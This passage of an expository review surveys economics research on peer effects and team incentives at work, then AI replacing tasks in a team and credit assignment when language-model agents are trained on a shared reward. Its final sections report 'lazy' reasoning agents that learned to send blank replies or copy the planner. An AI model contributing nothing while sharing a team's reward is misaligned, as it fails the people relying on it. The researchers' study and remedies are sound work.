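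Guryan and colleagues found no evidence that a playing partner's ability affects a professional golfer's score. They studied tournaments that assign partners at random, which rules out selection. Their preferred estimate rules out an effect larger than 0.043 strokes for each one-stroke difference in the partner's ability. Proportionally, that upper limit is about a quarter of the cashiers' response. They suggest that workers may learn with professional experience not to be affected by social forces. Golfers also compete for large prizes, which may leave little room for peer pressure to increase their effort.

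Competition for those prizes might link golfers' efforts, even though proximity does not. Brown (2011) found that other contestants did worse when a superstar played in a tournament. Relative pay can weaken incentives in this way, as the second section showed.

### When pay or dismissal links colleagues

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) studies fruit pickers on a British farm that used relative pay. Each day, the farm set the rate per kilogram so that the average picker earned a fixed hourly wage. It chose this scheme to keep shared luck, such as the weather and the condition of the fields, from affecting pay.

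If this wage was 6 pounds an hour and pickers averaged 10 kilograms an hour, the rate would be 60 pence per kilogram. If they all picked 15 kilograms, the rate would drop to 40 pence, and everyone would do 50% more work for the same money. One picker's effort therefore reduced the pay of all the others.

Halfway through the 2002 season the farm switched, without warning, to piece rates that did not depend on the pickers' average. The 2004 working paper compares the same 142 people before and after the switch, so its result is not affected by the turnover that complicated Lazear's. Their productivity rose by at least 50 per cent, and picking quality did not decline.

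Self-interest alone cannot explain such a large change. In a field of 40 people, one picker has little effect on the average, and the paper's model implies that selfish pickers would have reduced their effort by only about 1 per cent under relative pay. If they had cared as much about each other's pay as about their own, they would have picked even less than they did. Bandiera and colleagues find that the change fits pickers who put about twice as much weight on their own benefit as on the benefit to all their colleagues.

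The farm moved everyone to piece rates at once, so no group stayed on relative pay for comparison. Bandiera and colleagues control for many changes in workers, fields and the farm as a whole, but something else that changed mid-season could explain part of the rise. Their evidence on friends is less vulnerable to this problem because it comes from daily changes in who worked together. Under relative pay, people picked less when more of their friends were in the group, especially when the group was small. Bandiera and colleagues also found in the 2005 article that pickers held back only when they could monitor each other, which rules out pure altruism as the motive.

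Under piece rates, the number of friends in the group had no effect on productivity on average, but the friends' ability may matter. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, studied a firm in which neither pay nor production linked workers to each other. Workers were more productive beside friends who were more able than themselves, and less productive beside friends who were less able. These effects could cancel out in a group with both kinds of friend.

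The way a firm decides whom to dismiss can also link its workers' effort. Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco (2018), in *Input Allocation, Workforce Management and Productivity Spillovers*, studied an egg farm in Peru, where each worker fed his own batch of hens and collected their eggs. Workers produced independently, but neighbours in the same shed could see how many boxes each of them carried out.

The number of eggs a hen lays depends on its age. Each worker kept a batch of hens until they were about 80 weeks old and received a new one, so his neighbours' output changed for reasons unrelated to his own effort. The 2015 version of the paper uses about nine months of daily records from workplaces in 41 sheds, covering 99 batches. When better hens raised the output of a worker's neighbours by one standard deviation, his own output fell by almost a third of a standard deviation. The quality of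 his eggs fell by a similar amount.

Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco attribute this to free-riding. The managers could not observe effort and judged each worker partly by the whole group's output, so a worker whose neighbours did well was safer from dismissal and had less reason to work hard. The effect disappeared among workers who had a friend next to them and among those whose hens were productive enough to give them a good chance of a bonus for extra boxes.

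The cashiers also had a reason to free-ride, but peer pressure outweighed it. The Peruvian workers may have responded differently because their neighbours collected more eggs by having better hens, not by working harder, so a worker who collected fewer had less reason to feel ashamed.

Simulations based on the paper's model suggest that the farm could raise productivity by up to 20 per cent by distributing hens differently, and by about as much by changing its dismissal policy. These estimates depend on whether the model correctly explains why workers reduced their effort. The underlying point that a principal should judge a worker in light of the inputs he received seems more reliable than the 20 per cent estimate.

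### When the principal changes who assigns the work

In the egg study, a worker's behaviour changed because the farm gave his neighbour better hens. *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (Chan, 2016) instead examines a change in who decides which doctor treats each emergency patient.

The hospital had two treatment areas. In one, a triage nurse assigned each patient to one of two doctors until the hospital let the doctors divide the patients between themselves. In the other, the doctors had always divided patients themselves. The same doctors worked in both areas, so Chan could separate the effect of the new rule from differences between doctors and from changes that affected the whole department. His data cover six years.

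In the 2014 version of the paper, doctors worked 11 to 15 per cent faster when they divided the patients themselves. Chan found no difference in the quality of care, its cost or the number of orders doctors wrote. He concludes that doctors under the nurse's system kept patients longer than necessary to avoid getting new ones.

The nurse could see how many patients a doctor had, but not how much work each patient needed. Suppose one doctor's patient needs two hours, his colleague's needs three, and a new patient will arrive at some point during the third hour. Keeping a patient h hours too long lowers the first doctor's payoff by h², and getting a new patient lowers it by 4. If the nurse always chooses a doctor who is free, the first doctor will keep his patient for the whole third hour. Both doctors then look equally busy, and the nurse has to toss a coin.

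Chan's formula implies that the person assigning patients does best to send the new patient to the free doctor only three times out of four. Relying less on a signal that doctors can distort gives them less reason to distort it, so the first doctor delays by half an hour instead of an hour, and the new patient reaches the less busy doctor with probability 0.625 instead of 0.5.

Two doctors who work in the same place know more about each other. When the nurse assigned patients, doctors kept them longer if more people were arriving at the department, a sign that more work was coming. This pattern vanished when doctors divided the patients themselves, and it accounts for essentially all of the difference in speed between the two systems. The pattern was also much weaker in the nurse's system when another doctor was present in the same area. That doctor had no say over who got which patient,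 but being seen by a colleague discouraged some of the delay.

The doctors could have avoided work in a new way, by each waiting for the other to take the next patient. If they did, the waiting did not cancel the benefit. That result may depend on group size, since a doctor with one colleague can easily tell who is waiting.

Taking a task away can also change how someone works on the tasks that remain. Gong and Png (2022) ran a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and collect payment. When automation took over the payments, the same cashiers scanned over 10 per cent faster. In the conventional job, a cashier who scanned faster took longer to collect the payment, which suggests that effort on one task made the other more tiring. This spillover is between two tasks in one person's job, not between people, but it supports the assumption in Holmström and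 Milgrom's model that tasks compete for an agent's effort.

### Rewarding one person or both

In *Financial Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*, Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2021) tested how to divide a reward between people at different levels of an organisation. They worked with a public health programme in Sierra Leone. Each local unit has about eight health workers, who visit households, and one supervisor, who trains, advises and sometimes accompanies the workers.

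The researchers randomly chose some units to receive 2,000 leones for each visit a health worker reported. In some of these units the worker received all the money, in others the supervisor did, and in others the two split it equally. To avoid relying on the workers' own reports, they asked households how many visits they had received in the previous six months.

| Who received the payment | Visits per household | Increase over no payment |
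|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 | – |
| The worker or the supervisor alone | About 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Both, half each | 8.7 | 3.4 |

The figure of 7.4 is calculated from the paper's percentages, although its text gives 7.1. Paying the worker alone and paying the supervisor alone had about the same effect. Splitting the money equally between them would also have produced an increase of 2.1 if each person's effort had responded in proportion to his own pay and the two efforts had added up. The actual increase was 61 per cent larger than that. Only the shared payment led to a general improvement in care and health, including more antenatal visits and fewer fevers among young children.

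Deserranno and colleagues explain this by complementarity. Training makes each visit more productive, so it is more useful when the worker makes more visits. Supervisors who received half the payment increased their training and advice by almost exactly as much as those who received all of it, apparently because the worker's extra effort made up for the supervisor's smaller reward. Sharing the payment also helped more when workers were inexperienced and so depended more on their supervisor.

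Another possible explanation is that the first 1,000 leones motivate people far more than the next 1,000. Deserranno and colleagues think this unlikely for people on low incomes who could easily make more visits, and they found that the response did not change sharply with wealth or travelling distance. Resentment doesn't seem to explain the result either, because few workers learned what their supervisor received.

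The evidence for effort spillovers is less direct than the evidence for sharing the reward. When only workers received money, supervisors' effort rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. When only supervisors received it, visits rose by 40 per cent, but part of the increase may have come from supervisors' own work and from small payments they passed on to workers. If supervisors could have passed money on easily, it would have mattered less who received it first.

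In the study's model, the best division gives 54 per cent to the worker and 46 per cent to the supervisor, but this division is sensitive to the strength of the complementarity, so it may not suit other organisations. An experiment in Mexican schools by Behrman and colleagues (2015) points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Test scores improved most when pupils, teachers and administrators all received rewards, but that scheme also added group incentives, so the improvement may not have come from complementary efforts.

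### Comparing the signs and sizes

Herbst and Mas (2015), in *Peer effects on worker output in the laboratory generalize to the field*, combined estimates from many studies and found that when the average productivity of a worker's peers rises by 10 per cent, his own rises by about 1 per cent. The cashiers' response of 1.7 per cent is somewhat larger, and the golfers' is smaller. The 1 per cent figure is an average of the effects of more productive peers, some positive and some negative.

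The table mostly uses figures from working papers, which may differ slightly from the published ones.

| Study and workers | What changed | Response | Likely channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mas and Moretti, cashiers | Colleagues' usual speed rose by 10% | Positive: 1.7% faster | Social pressure |
| Smith School of Business, call handlers | Colleagues filled both adjacent desks | Positive: 7% more calls | Social pressure |
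| Guryan and colleagues, golfers | Random draw of playing partners | None found; at most 0.043 strokes per stroke | – |
| Bandiera and colleagues, fruit pickers | Piece rates replaced relative pay | At least 50% more output, so relative pay had held effort back | Concern for colleagues who could monitor each other |
| Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco, egg workers | Better hens raised neighbours' output by one standard deviation | Negative: almost a third of a standard deviation less output | Free-riding through dismissal policy |
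| Chan, doctors | Doctors, not a nurse, assigned patients | 11–15% faster | Less delay to avoid new patients |
| Deserranno and colleagues, health workers | Worker and supervisor shared a payment that had gone to one of them | Positive: 17% more visits | Complementary efforts |
| Gong and Png, cashiers | Automation took over payments | Over 10% faster scanning by the same person | Less competition between tasks |

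These effect sizes can't be ranked against each other, because a third of a standard deviation could be a large or a small percentage, depending on how much output normally varies. The figures for fruit pickers and doctors also measure responses to a rule that changed for everyone. They combine people's responses to their own incentives with their responses to each other, so they don't isolate the effect of one colleague's extra effort.

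The studies of cashiers, call handlers and golfers measure the influence of people nearby, while those of egg workers, doctors and automated payments come closer to measuring the effect of a change in assignment. The egg study is the only one of these in which a colleague's working conditions change while the worker's own inputs and pay scheme stay the same, but the colleague received better hens, not a new task. A direct test would randomly give a task to one member of a team, keep everyone else's tasks and pay the same, and measure the others' effort and the team's results.

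Researchers also tend to study jobs in which a firm records each person's output, often several times a day. Cornelissen and colleagues instead studied wages across a large local labour market, so that their results would apply beyond a single firm or occupation. Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco report that an earlier version of that study found only small peer effects on wages. Spillovers may be weak in most jobs, or workers may raise each other's effort without employers paying them more for it.

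## What happens to the other workers when one task is given to an AI system?

An employer who gives one worker's task to an AI system no longer has to pay that worker, but may have to pay his colleagues more to keep them working. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, study this using Winter's chain from the third section, in which each worker idles if he sees the one before him idle. If the AI does its task regardless of what earlier workers did, idling no longer spreads past it, so those workers have less to lose by idling.

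### One AI in a chain of three

In the model, tasks are complements and every worker has the same cost of effort. The AI's work is as useful as a worker's, and running it costs the principal the same as effort costs a worker. The AI differs only in that it always works without needing an incentive. The principal has one AI and announces the bonuses and the probability that the AI will take each task. Each worker then sees whether the previous task was done, but not who did it.

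The smallest bonus that makes worker i work is

c / (pₙ − zᵢ)

where c is the cost of effort, pₙ is the probability of success if all n tasks get done, and zᵢ is the probability if worker i idles and the others respond. If no AI comes after him, only the i − 1 tasks before his get done, so zᵢ = pᵢ₋₁. If the AI has a later task k, the chain reaction stops there, because the AI works and the next worker sees a finished task and works as well. Then n − k + i tasks get done, and zᵢ = pₙ₋ₖ₊ᵢ. When the AI's place is uncertain, zᵢ is the average of these values, weighted by how likely worker i thinks each place is, given that he still has his own task.

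Suppose effort and the AI each cost 6, and the probability of success is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 when nobody, one, two or all three work. The principal's expected cost is 0.8 times the bonuses she promises the workers, plus 6 if she uses the AI.

| Task the AI takes | First worker's bonus | Middle worker's bonus | Last worker's bonus | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.57 | 10 | 15 | 26.86 |
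| First | – | 10 | 15 | 26 |
| Middle | 15 | – | 15 | 30 |
| Last | 10 | 15 | – | 26 |
| First or last, with equal chance | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25.60 |

Replacing the last worker with an AI system saves the principal only 0.86. He expects 12 in pay and the AI costs 6, so the saving is 6 before the other workers' bonuses change. But the middle worker now knows that the last task will get done even if he idles, so his bonus has to rise from 10 to 15, which costs the principal 4. The first worker's bonus also has to rise, from 8.57 to 10, which costs another 1.14. If the principal did not raise their bonuses, both would idle, and the probability of success would drop from 0.8 to 0.2.

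Replacing the first worker also saves 0.86, because his expected pay is 6.86 and the AI costs 6. There is no earlier worker whose incentive could weaken. Giving the AI the middle task saves 2 in wages but requires paying the first worker 5.14 more, because his idling no longer leads anyone else to idle.

Cheng and colleagues call this extra pay for earlier workers the indirect incentive cost. They also identify a direct incentive cost, which concerns the worker whose own task the AI might take. In the equal lottery, a first worker who still has his task can infer that the AI has the last one, so he needs to be paid 10. If he thought there was only a one-half chance of this, 9.23 would be enough. The more often the AI takes a worker's task, the more strongly he suspects, when he does have it, that the AI has a later one.

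### Why the principal draws lots

Replacing either the first or the last worker with the AI costs 26, but choosing between them at random lowers the cost to 25.60. The whole saving comes from the middle worker, who needs 10 if he knows the AI comes before him and 15 if he knows it comes after him, an average of 12.50. If he knows only that the two are equally likely, he needs 12. Halac and colleagues' secret bonuses save money in the same way.

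Cheng and colleagues prove that when the chain has at least three workers, the best plan always uses a lottery to choose which task the AI takes. With exactly three, the AI should never take the middle task, and it should take the last at least as often as the first. In the example, the best plan gives the AI the first task about 45 per cent of the time and the last about 55 per cent, but this saves less than a cent compared with an equal lottery. The equal lottery itself saves only 1.5 per cent compared with always replacing the same worker, so even a small cost of switching between people and the AI could erase the benefit.

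The advice not to give the middle worker's task to the AI depends on who can see whose work. Cheng and colleagues also consider a team in which several workers act at the same time and a manager acts after seeing what each has done. Under a further condition on the probabilities of success, the AI should take a worker's task, never the manager's.

The principal may also do best to leave the AI out of some projects. Suppose the probability of success when nobody works is 0.02 instead of 0.1. If the AI is certain to be on the team, at least one task will always get done, so the lower probability gives the workers no extra reason to work, and the best lottery still costs about 25.60. By the paper's formulas, the principal should use the AI on only about 60 per cent of projects, nearly always for the last task. The first worker then can't rely on the AI, so his bonus drops from 10 to about 8.90,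 and the principal's expected cost falls to 25.54.

For three workers, the principal should leave some AI capacity unused if and only if p₁² is greater than p₀ × p₃, meaning that the first finished task multiplies the chance of success by more than the other two do together. Here the first task multiplies it by 10 and the other two by 4, so some capacity should stay unused. In the original example the factors are 2 and 4, so the principal should use the AI every time.

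### Who gains and who loses

The table compares the team without AI and the team with the equal lottery. A worker's surplus after the cost of effort is zero on projects where the AI does his task.

| Worker | Bonus without AI | Bonus with the lottery | Surplus without AI | Surplus with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.57 | 10 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Middle | 10 | 12 | 2 | 3.60 |
| Last | 15 | 15 | 6 | 3 |

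Cheng and colleagues emphasise that no bonus falls and that the gap between the highest and lowest bonuses narrows. Both are true in general for a team of three under the best plan. But the last worker gets the same bonus only when he works, and in this example he works half as often. In general, the middle worker gains, the last worker loses, and the first may gain or lose.

The workers' total surplus falls by 1.26, the same amount the principal saves. The two must be equal in the model because the AI costs as much as the effort it replaces and the project succeeds just as often. Efficiency would improve only if the AI were cheaper or better than the worker.

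### How far the assumptions carry

Cheng and colleagues show that this principal would prefer an AI that idles whenever the worker before it has idled to one that always works. She could then give the AI the last task every time without weakening anyone's incentive, and in the example her cost would drop to 20.86. The AI would never idle, because the threat of it doing so would keep everyone working. Cheng and colleagues doubt that existing AI systems can monitor and respond in this way. However, a simple check that halts the work until the previous step is complete might have the same effect, so the incentive cost of a reliable AI may depend on how the principal sets up the workflow. AI agents that learn from a shared reward may also reduce their effort, in which case they would need incentives of their own.

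The lottery works only if workers cannot tell who did the previous task. As evidence that they cannot, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yan and others, in which people working in groups correctly identified only 30.8 per cent of their AI teammates. But in Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), 94.5 per cent of participants with an AI partner identified it correctly after 40 minutes, without having been told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Some of this reflected a general suspicion that partners were AIs, since only 57.4 per cent of participants with a human partner correctly identified them as human. Ju and Aral's participants also exchanged messages with their partners throughout, while a worker in the chain sees only whether a task is finished. Secrecy is therefore more plausible when workers only pass on finished work than when they talk to each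 other.

If everyone can see where the AI is and the principal sets pay afterwards, randomising no longer helps, and her cost returns to 26. She does much worse if workers find out after she has fixed the bonuses for the lottery. When they learn that the AI has the last task, the bonuses of 10 and 12 are too small to motivate them, so both workers idle and the chance of success is again only 0.2.

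The principal must also keep to the odds she announced. With bonuses of 10, 12 and 15, a project costs her 27.60 if the AI takes the first task but 23.60 if it takes the last, so she is tempted to give it the last task every time. Workers who expected this would demand the higher bonuses, and her cost would return to 26. Cheng and colleagues suggest running the lottery by alternating people and AI across projects or shifts, but a rota that everyone knows would reveal which task the AI has. Workers would need to check the odds over many projects without learning the result for any one of them.

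Many employers use AI to help with a task rather than take it over. Cheng and colleagues find that splitting a task between a worker and an AI is never worthwhile. In the example, letting the AI do half of the last task would raise the cost to almost 32. The result depends on their assumption that if the worker neglects his half, the AI's half still has an even chance of counting as the whole task. Neglecting his half therefore does half as much damage as neglecting the whole task would, so he needs the same bonus of 15 for half the work.

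If a half-finished task were worth nothing, the last worker would need a reward of only 3 / 0.4 = 7.50. The earlier workers would still fear the chain reaction, because the AI could not finish the last task alone. The total cost would be 23.86, less than with the lottery. AI assistance may therefore be better than replacement when the human part of the task is indispensable.

The model also assumes that AI is scarce. If the principal had three AIs at a cost of 6 each, she would replace every worker and pay 18. Cheng and colleagues accept this, but argue that firms still have to choose which tasks to automate because computing is costly.

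### Less effort or worse coordination?

The model leaves out feelings and clumsiness, which matter a lot when people work directly beside an AI. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) found in *Super Mario Meets AI* that automation lowered team performance in a video game that the AI played better than people did. Kogut describes the design in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024). In the experiment, 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds, collecting ingredients for a recipe. Two teams at a time shared a screen and had to avoid running into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams.

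When playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients a round and people collected 6.4. Yet in the first round after an AI replaced one member, teams with an AI collected 8 per cent fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the last round.

Part of the decline was plainly poor coordination. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people in teams with an AI anticipated each other's movements less well and bumped into teammates more often. The evidence on effort is weaker, because Kogut relies on surveys when he reports that motivation, effort and trust fell. Individual output fell too, but players who keep colliding with others will collect less even if they try just as hard. The recovery within six rounds also suggests that people were learning to play with the AI, although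 their motivation could have recovered as well.

All-human teams that shared a screen with an AI also did worse in the first round after the change, and contributed as much to the overall loss as the teams with the AI. Their own members had not changed, so the AI affected the output of a neighbouring team. It is unclear whether it also affected that team's effort, because an unfamiliar player on the same screen could have disrupted their routines directly. Teams of highly skilled players collected slightly more after an AI joined them, which is easier to explain by better coordination than by a greater liking for AI. In the surveys, 84 per cent of participants preferred their human teammates, even though the whole team received a bonus if it did well.

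That dislike may not extend to AI systems that people can talk to. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing by one of the researchers, describes a randomised trial with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In the paper of the same name, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues report that participants felt more positive emotions when they worked with a language-based AI, and suggest that it can partly fill the social and motivational role of a human teammate. These emotions were self-reported, like the lower effort in the video game, and people who feel better about work do not necessarily work harder.

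### Checking an AI's advice

A person's effort may also fall because an AI makes it less useful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter who can follow an AI's recommendation or examine the application himself. Suppose he gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.2 through the effort of examining an application, which always reveals the right answer. He then examines it only if he is less than 80 per cent sure of the AI's advice. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, he examines every application and makes no mistakes, but if it is right 85 per cent of the time, he examines none and is wrong in 15 per cent of cases. AI quality and human effort are substitutes in this example, and the better AI leads to worse decisions.

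Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He randomly gave each recruiter no AI or one of three AIs, told those with an AI how accurate it was, and paid a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accurate judgments. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice phase. The figures for recruiters with AI are his estimated effects added to the average for recruiters without AI.

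| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 75–76% | 29–30 |
| 85% | 74–75% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, a clear difference in the predicted direction. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those without AI, so the difference arose because the weaker AI made people take more time. Recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, which was Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort. They may have spent the extra time puzzling over advice they did not trust.

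The effect on decisions is less certain. The difference in recruiters' accuracy between the two imperfect AIs could easily be due to chance. It is borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence. A recruiter who always followed the 85 per cent AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it actually were. They followed its advice in only about 74 per cent of cases. On these figures, they lost more accuracy by overruling good advice than by failing to check bad advice.

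### When effort takes a different form

Ju and Aral's experiment shows that a change in the kind of work people do can easily look like a fall in effort. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to create advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could write text, choose images and send messages, but it could not submit the finished advertisements. Every participant could win a $100 prize for the quantity and quality of their work.

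People with an AI partner moved much of their effort from writing to giving instructions. They made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner, and the AI did 58 per cent of the text work, compared with 50 per cent for a human partner. But they sent 56 per cent more messages, with a larger share about the task and a smaller share of social conversation, and they submitted 50 per cent more advertisements per person. A manager who counted only edits would wrongly conclude that they were leaving the work to the AI. Independent raters scored their text higher than that of human pairs and their images slightly lower, and the two groups' advertisements attracted clicks at similar rates on the social network X.

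People working with an AI each produced 50 per cent more advertisements than people in human pairs, but a human pair has two people, so it still produced about a third more than one person with an AI. In this experiment, then, the AI did not fully replace the second person. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show how much the AI added. It also can't show why people in human pairs each produced less. They may have been free-riding on each other, or they may have worked just as hard but spent more of the time agreeing on what to do.

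## How is a shared reward divided among AI agents in training?

In Cheng and colleagues' model, the AI always does its task. But when a developer trains several AI agents as a team, one of them may end up contributing almost nothing. The developer, who is the principal here, chooses a reward, a number that training teaches the agents to increase. She can often score only the team's final answer. Credit assignment is computer scientists' term for working out how much each agent's actions contributed to that score.

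### What effort means for an AI agent

An AI agent can do more or less for its team, even though it doesn't get tired. It can use more computation on a problem, usually by generating more text before it answers. During training, it can explore by trying actions whose results it hasn't yet learned. It can also choose an action that lowers its own reward but helps another agent.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies such a costly action in a game based on Holmström's model of teams. Each of two agents must pick an option without knowing which one is unsafe, and only its partner can look that up. A partner that does so loses 0.10 and the chance to earn 0.35 from a question of its own, so it gives up 0.45 in all. In one experiment, success earns the two agents a total of 1, and Malenfant varies how they share it. The lookup is worthwhile for the pair, but the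 agent that makes it gains only if its share exceeds 0.45.

Malenfant put 3,015 such decisions to each of five language models, varying the shares and lookup costs. GPT-5.6 Sol switched choices at almost exactly the share the theory predicts, with an average error of 0.013. Claude Fable 5 made the lookup in 97.9 per cent of the cases where doing so left it worse off, although it correctly identified which choice was better for it. In some of its written explanations, it acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

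These models only read about the payoffs in a prompt. Training an agent on a reward changes its behaviour directly, and the agent may do little for reasons unrelated to cost.

### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, and training makes actions followed by high rewards more likely and those followed by low rewards less likely. If every agent receives the team's whole result as its reward, none gains by free-riding. But an agent can still learn to do very little, because its reward also depends on what the other agents did, which makes its own contribution hard to detect.

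Suppose each agent in a team works in half of the training runs, chosen at random, and each agent that works adds 1 to the shared reward. An agent's own work raises its reward by 1 whatever the team's size, but its colleagues' behaviour makes that reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in a team of two and 5 in a team of 101. Detecting the agent's contribution equally reliably therefore takes about 100 times as many training runs in the larger team.

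A larger reward does not help, because it magnifies the other agents' effect on an agent's reward as much as the agent's own. The developer needs a reward that depends less on what the other agents do. This problem differs from moral hazard, where a large enough bonus makes a person work.

### The difference reward

The difference reward is the team's result minus the result it would have had if one agent had taken some default action instead, such as doing nothing. Let G be the team's result, aᵢ agent i's action, dᵢ its default action and a₋ᵢ the actions of all the others. Then

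Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

This reward keeps the agent aligned with the team:

1. Suppose agent i switches from aᵢ to another action, bᵢ, while the others carry on as before.
2. The first term changes by G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which is the change in the team's result.
3. The second term stays the same, because it does not contain the agent's own action.
4. The agent's reward therefore rises whenever the team's result does, and by the same amount.

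In the team of 101, an agent's difference reward is 1 when it works and 0 when it idles, whatever the other 100 do. All the noise disappears because the team's reward is the sum of the agents' contributions. Some noise remains if the value of one agent's work depends on what others do.

Researchers developed this idea for large groups of simple learning programs. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an agent's reward factored if the overall system benefits whenever that reward rises, and *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that every difference reward has this property. Rewarding each agent with the team's whole result is also factored, but *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that agents find this reward harder to learn from because it still includes the effects of other agents' activity.

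### Difference rewards and Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is another way to divide a team's result. Each agent gets the average of what it adds when the agents join the team one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the first section's two-task example with complements, the first agent to join raises the chance of success by 0.2 and the second by 0.4, so each agent's average is 0.3. With substitutes, the contributions are 0.4 and 0.2, and the average is again 0.3. The table assumes that both agents work and that the default is to idle.

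| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward for each agent | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both difference rewards together | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value for each agent | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both Shapley values together | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Team's gain compared with both idling | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Shapley values always add up to the team's gain, while difference rewards add up to more than that gain when the agents are complements and less when they are substitutes. This mismatch does not matter in training, because the reward is only a number and there is no budget to balance. It would matter if the developer were dividing money, as in Holmström's team.

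Unlike the difference reward, the Shapley value can reward an agent for work that hurts the team. Suppose the agents in the substitutes project interfere with each other, so the chance of success is 0.5 if one works but only 0.45 if both do. When both work, each agent's difference reward is −0.05, so one of them learns to stop. Each agent's Shapley value is the average of 0.4, its contribution when working alone, and −0.05. That average is 0.175, so both agents learn to keep working even though the team would do better with one.

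Difference rewards also take less computation. A team of ten needs ten extra results, one without each agent, while exact Shapley values require the results of all 1,024 possible subgroups. But neither method solves the coordination problem that complements create. If a project needs both agents and one is idle, the other gets no credit under either method for working, so the agents may never learn that they should both work.

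### Value decomposition and the first lazy agents

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. When a team shares one reward, one agent may learn to do the task while another learns to do nothing. This can happen because the second agent's early exploration interferes with the first agent's work and lowers the shared reward, which discourages the second agent from acting.

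Their remedy, value decomposition, trains a neural network to predict the team's result as a sum of separate values, one for each agent. Each agent then chooses the action that maximizes its own value. In the two-task example, if training covers all four combinations of working and idling equally often, the best-fitting sum credits each agent with 0.3 for working, whether the tasks are complements or substitutes. A sum cannot represent one agent's work being worth more or less when the other works.

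A later method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible formula, as *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, doubt that such methods suit language models, because the same message can help in one context and hurt in another. They also discuss the counterfactual baselines that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, which compare an agent's action with its alternatives by using a central network to predict what the team would have achieved. These baselines work best when an agent has a short list of possible actions, but a language model can write almost anything.

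### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Researchers met the same problem when they began to train language models in teams. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a method called ReMA, in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a mathematics problem. One language model plays both roles under different instructions, and both agents receive the same reward, which depends only on the final answer.

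After training, the reasoning agent often sent blank replies or copied the planner. One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoning agent first sent a blank reply, then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues hid one of its messages from the model and recorded how much the model's prediction of the next message changed. Both agents had a substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. The team solved 75.0 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, before training and 74.4 per cent after.

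Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to an averaging step. ReMA divides each turn's learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation so that long conversations do not dominate. A turn in a successful two-turn conversation therefore counts twice as much as a turn in a successful four-turn one. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies were shorter, so training reinforced them more strongly when they succeeded.

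This explanation is incomplete. The paper claims that the averaging also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong. But by its own formula, when the answer is wrong, training discourages each turn of a short conversation more strongly than each turn of a long one. The averaging should therefore encourage laziness only while lazy conversations succeed often enough.

The researchers' own method, Dr. MAMR, changes the training in four ways:

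1. It no longer divides by the number of turns.
2. It rewards each message for its influence on the next one. To keep one lucky phrasing from deciding the score, it averages the influence of messages with nearly the same meaning.
3. It lets the reasoning agent issue a restart command that discards its earlier replies. The command earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.
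4. It adds the influence and restart scores, each with a weight of 0.1, to the score for the final answer.

The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Size of model | One agent trained alone | Team with shared reward (ReMA) | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

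With a shared reward, the team did worse than a single agent at every model size. Dr. MAMR did better than both, though some of its gains were small. On one benchmark of 30 problems, for example, its 7-billion-parameter team solved one more problem than the single agent.

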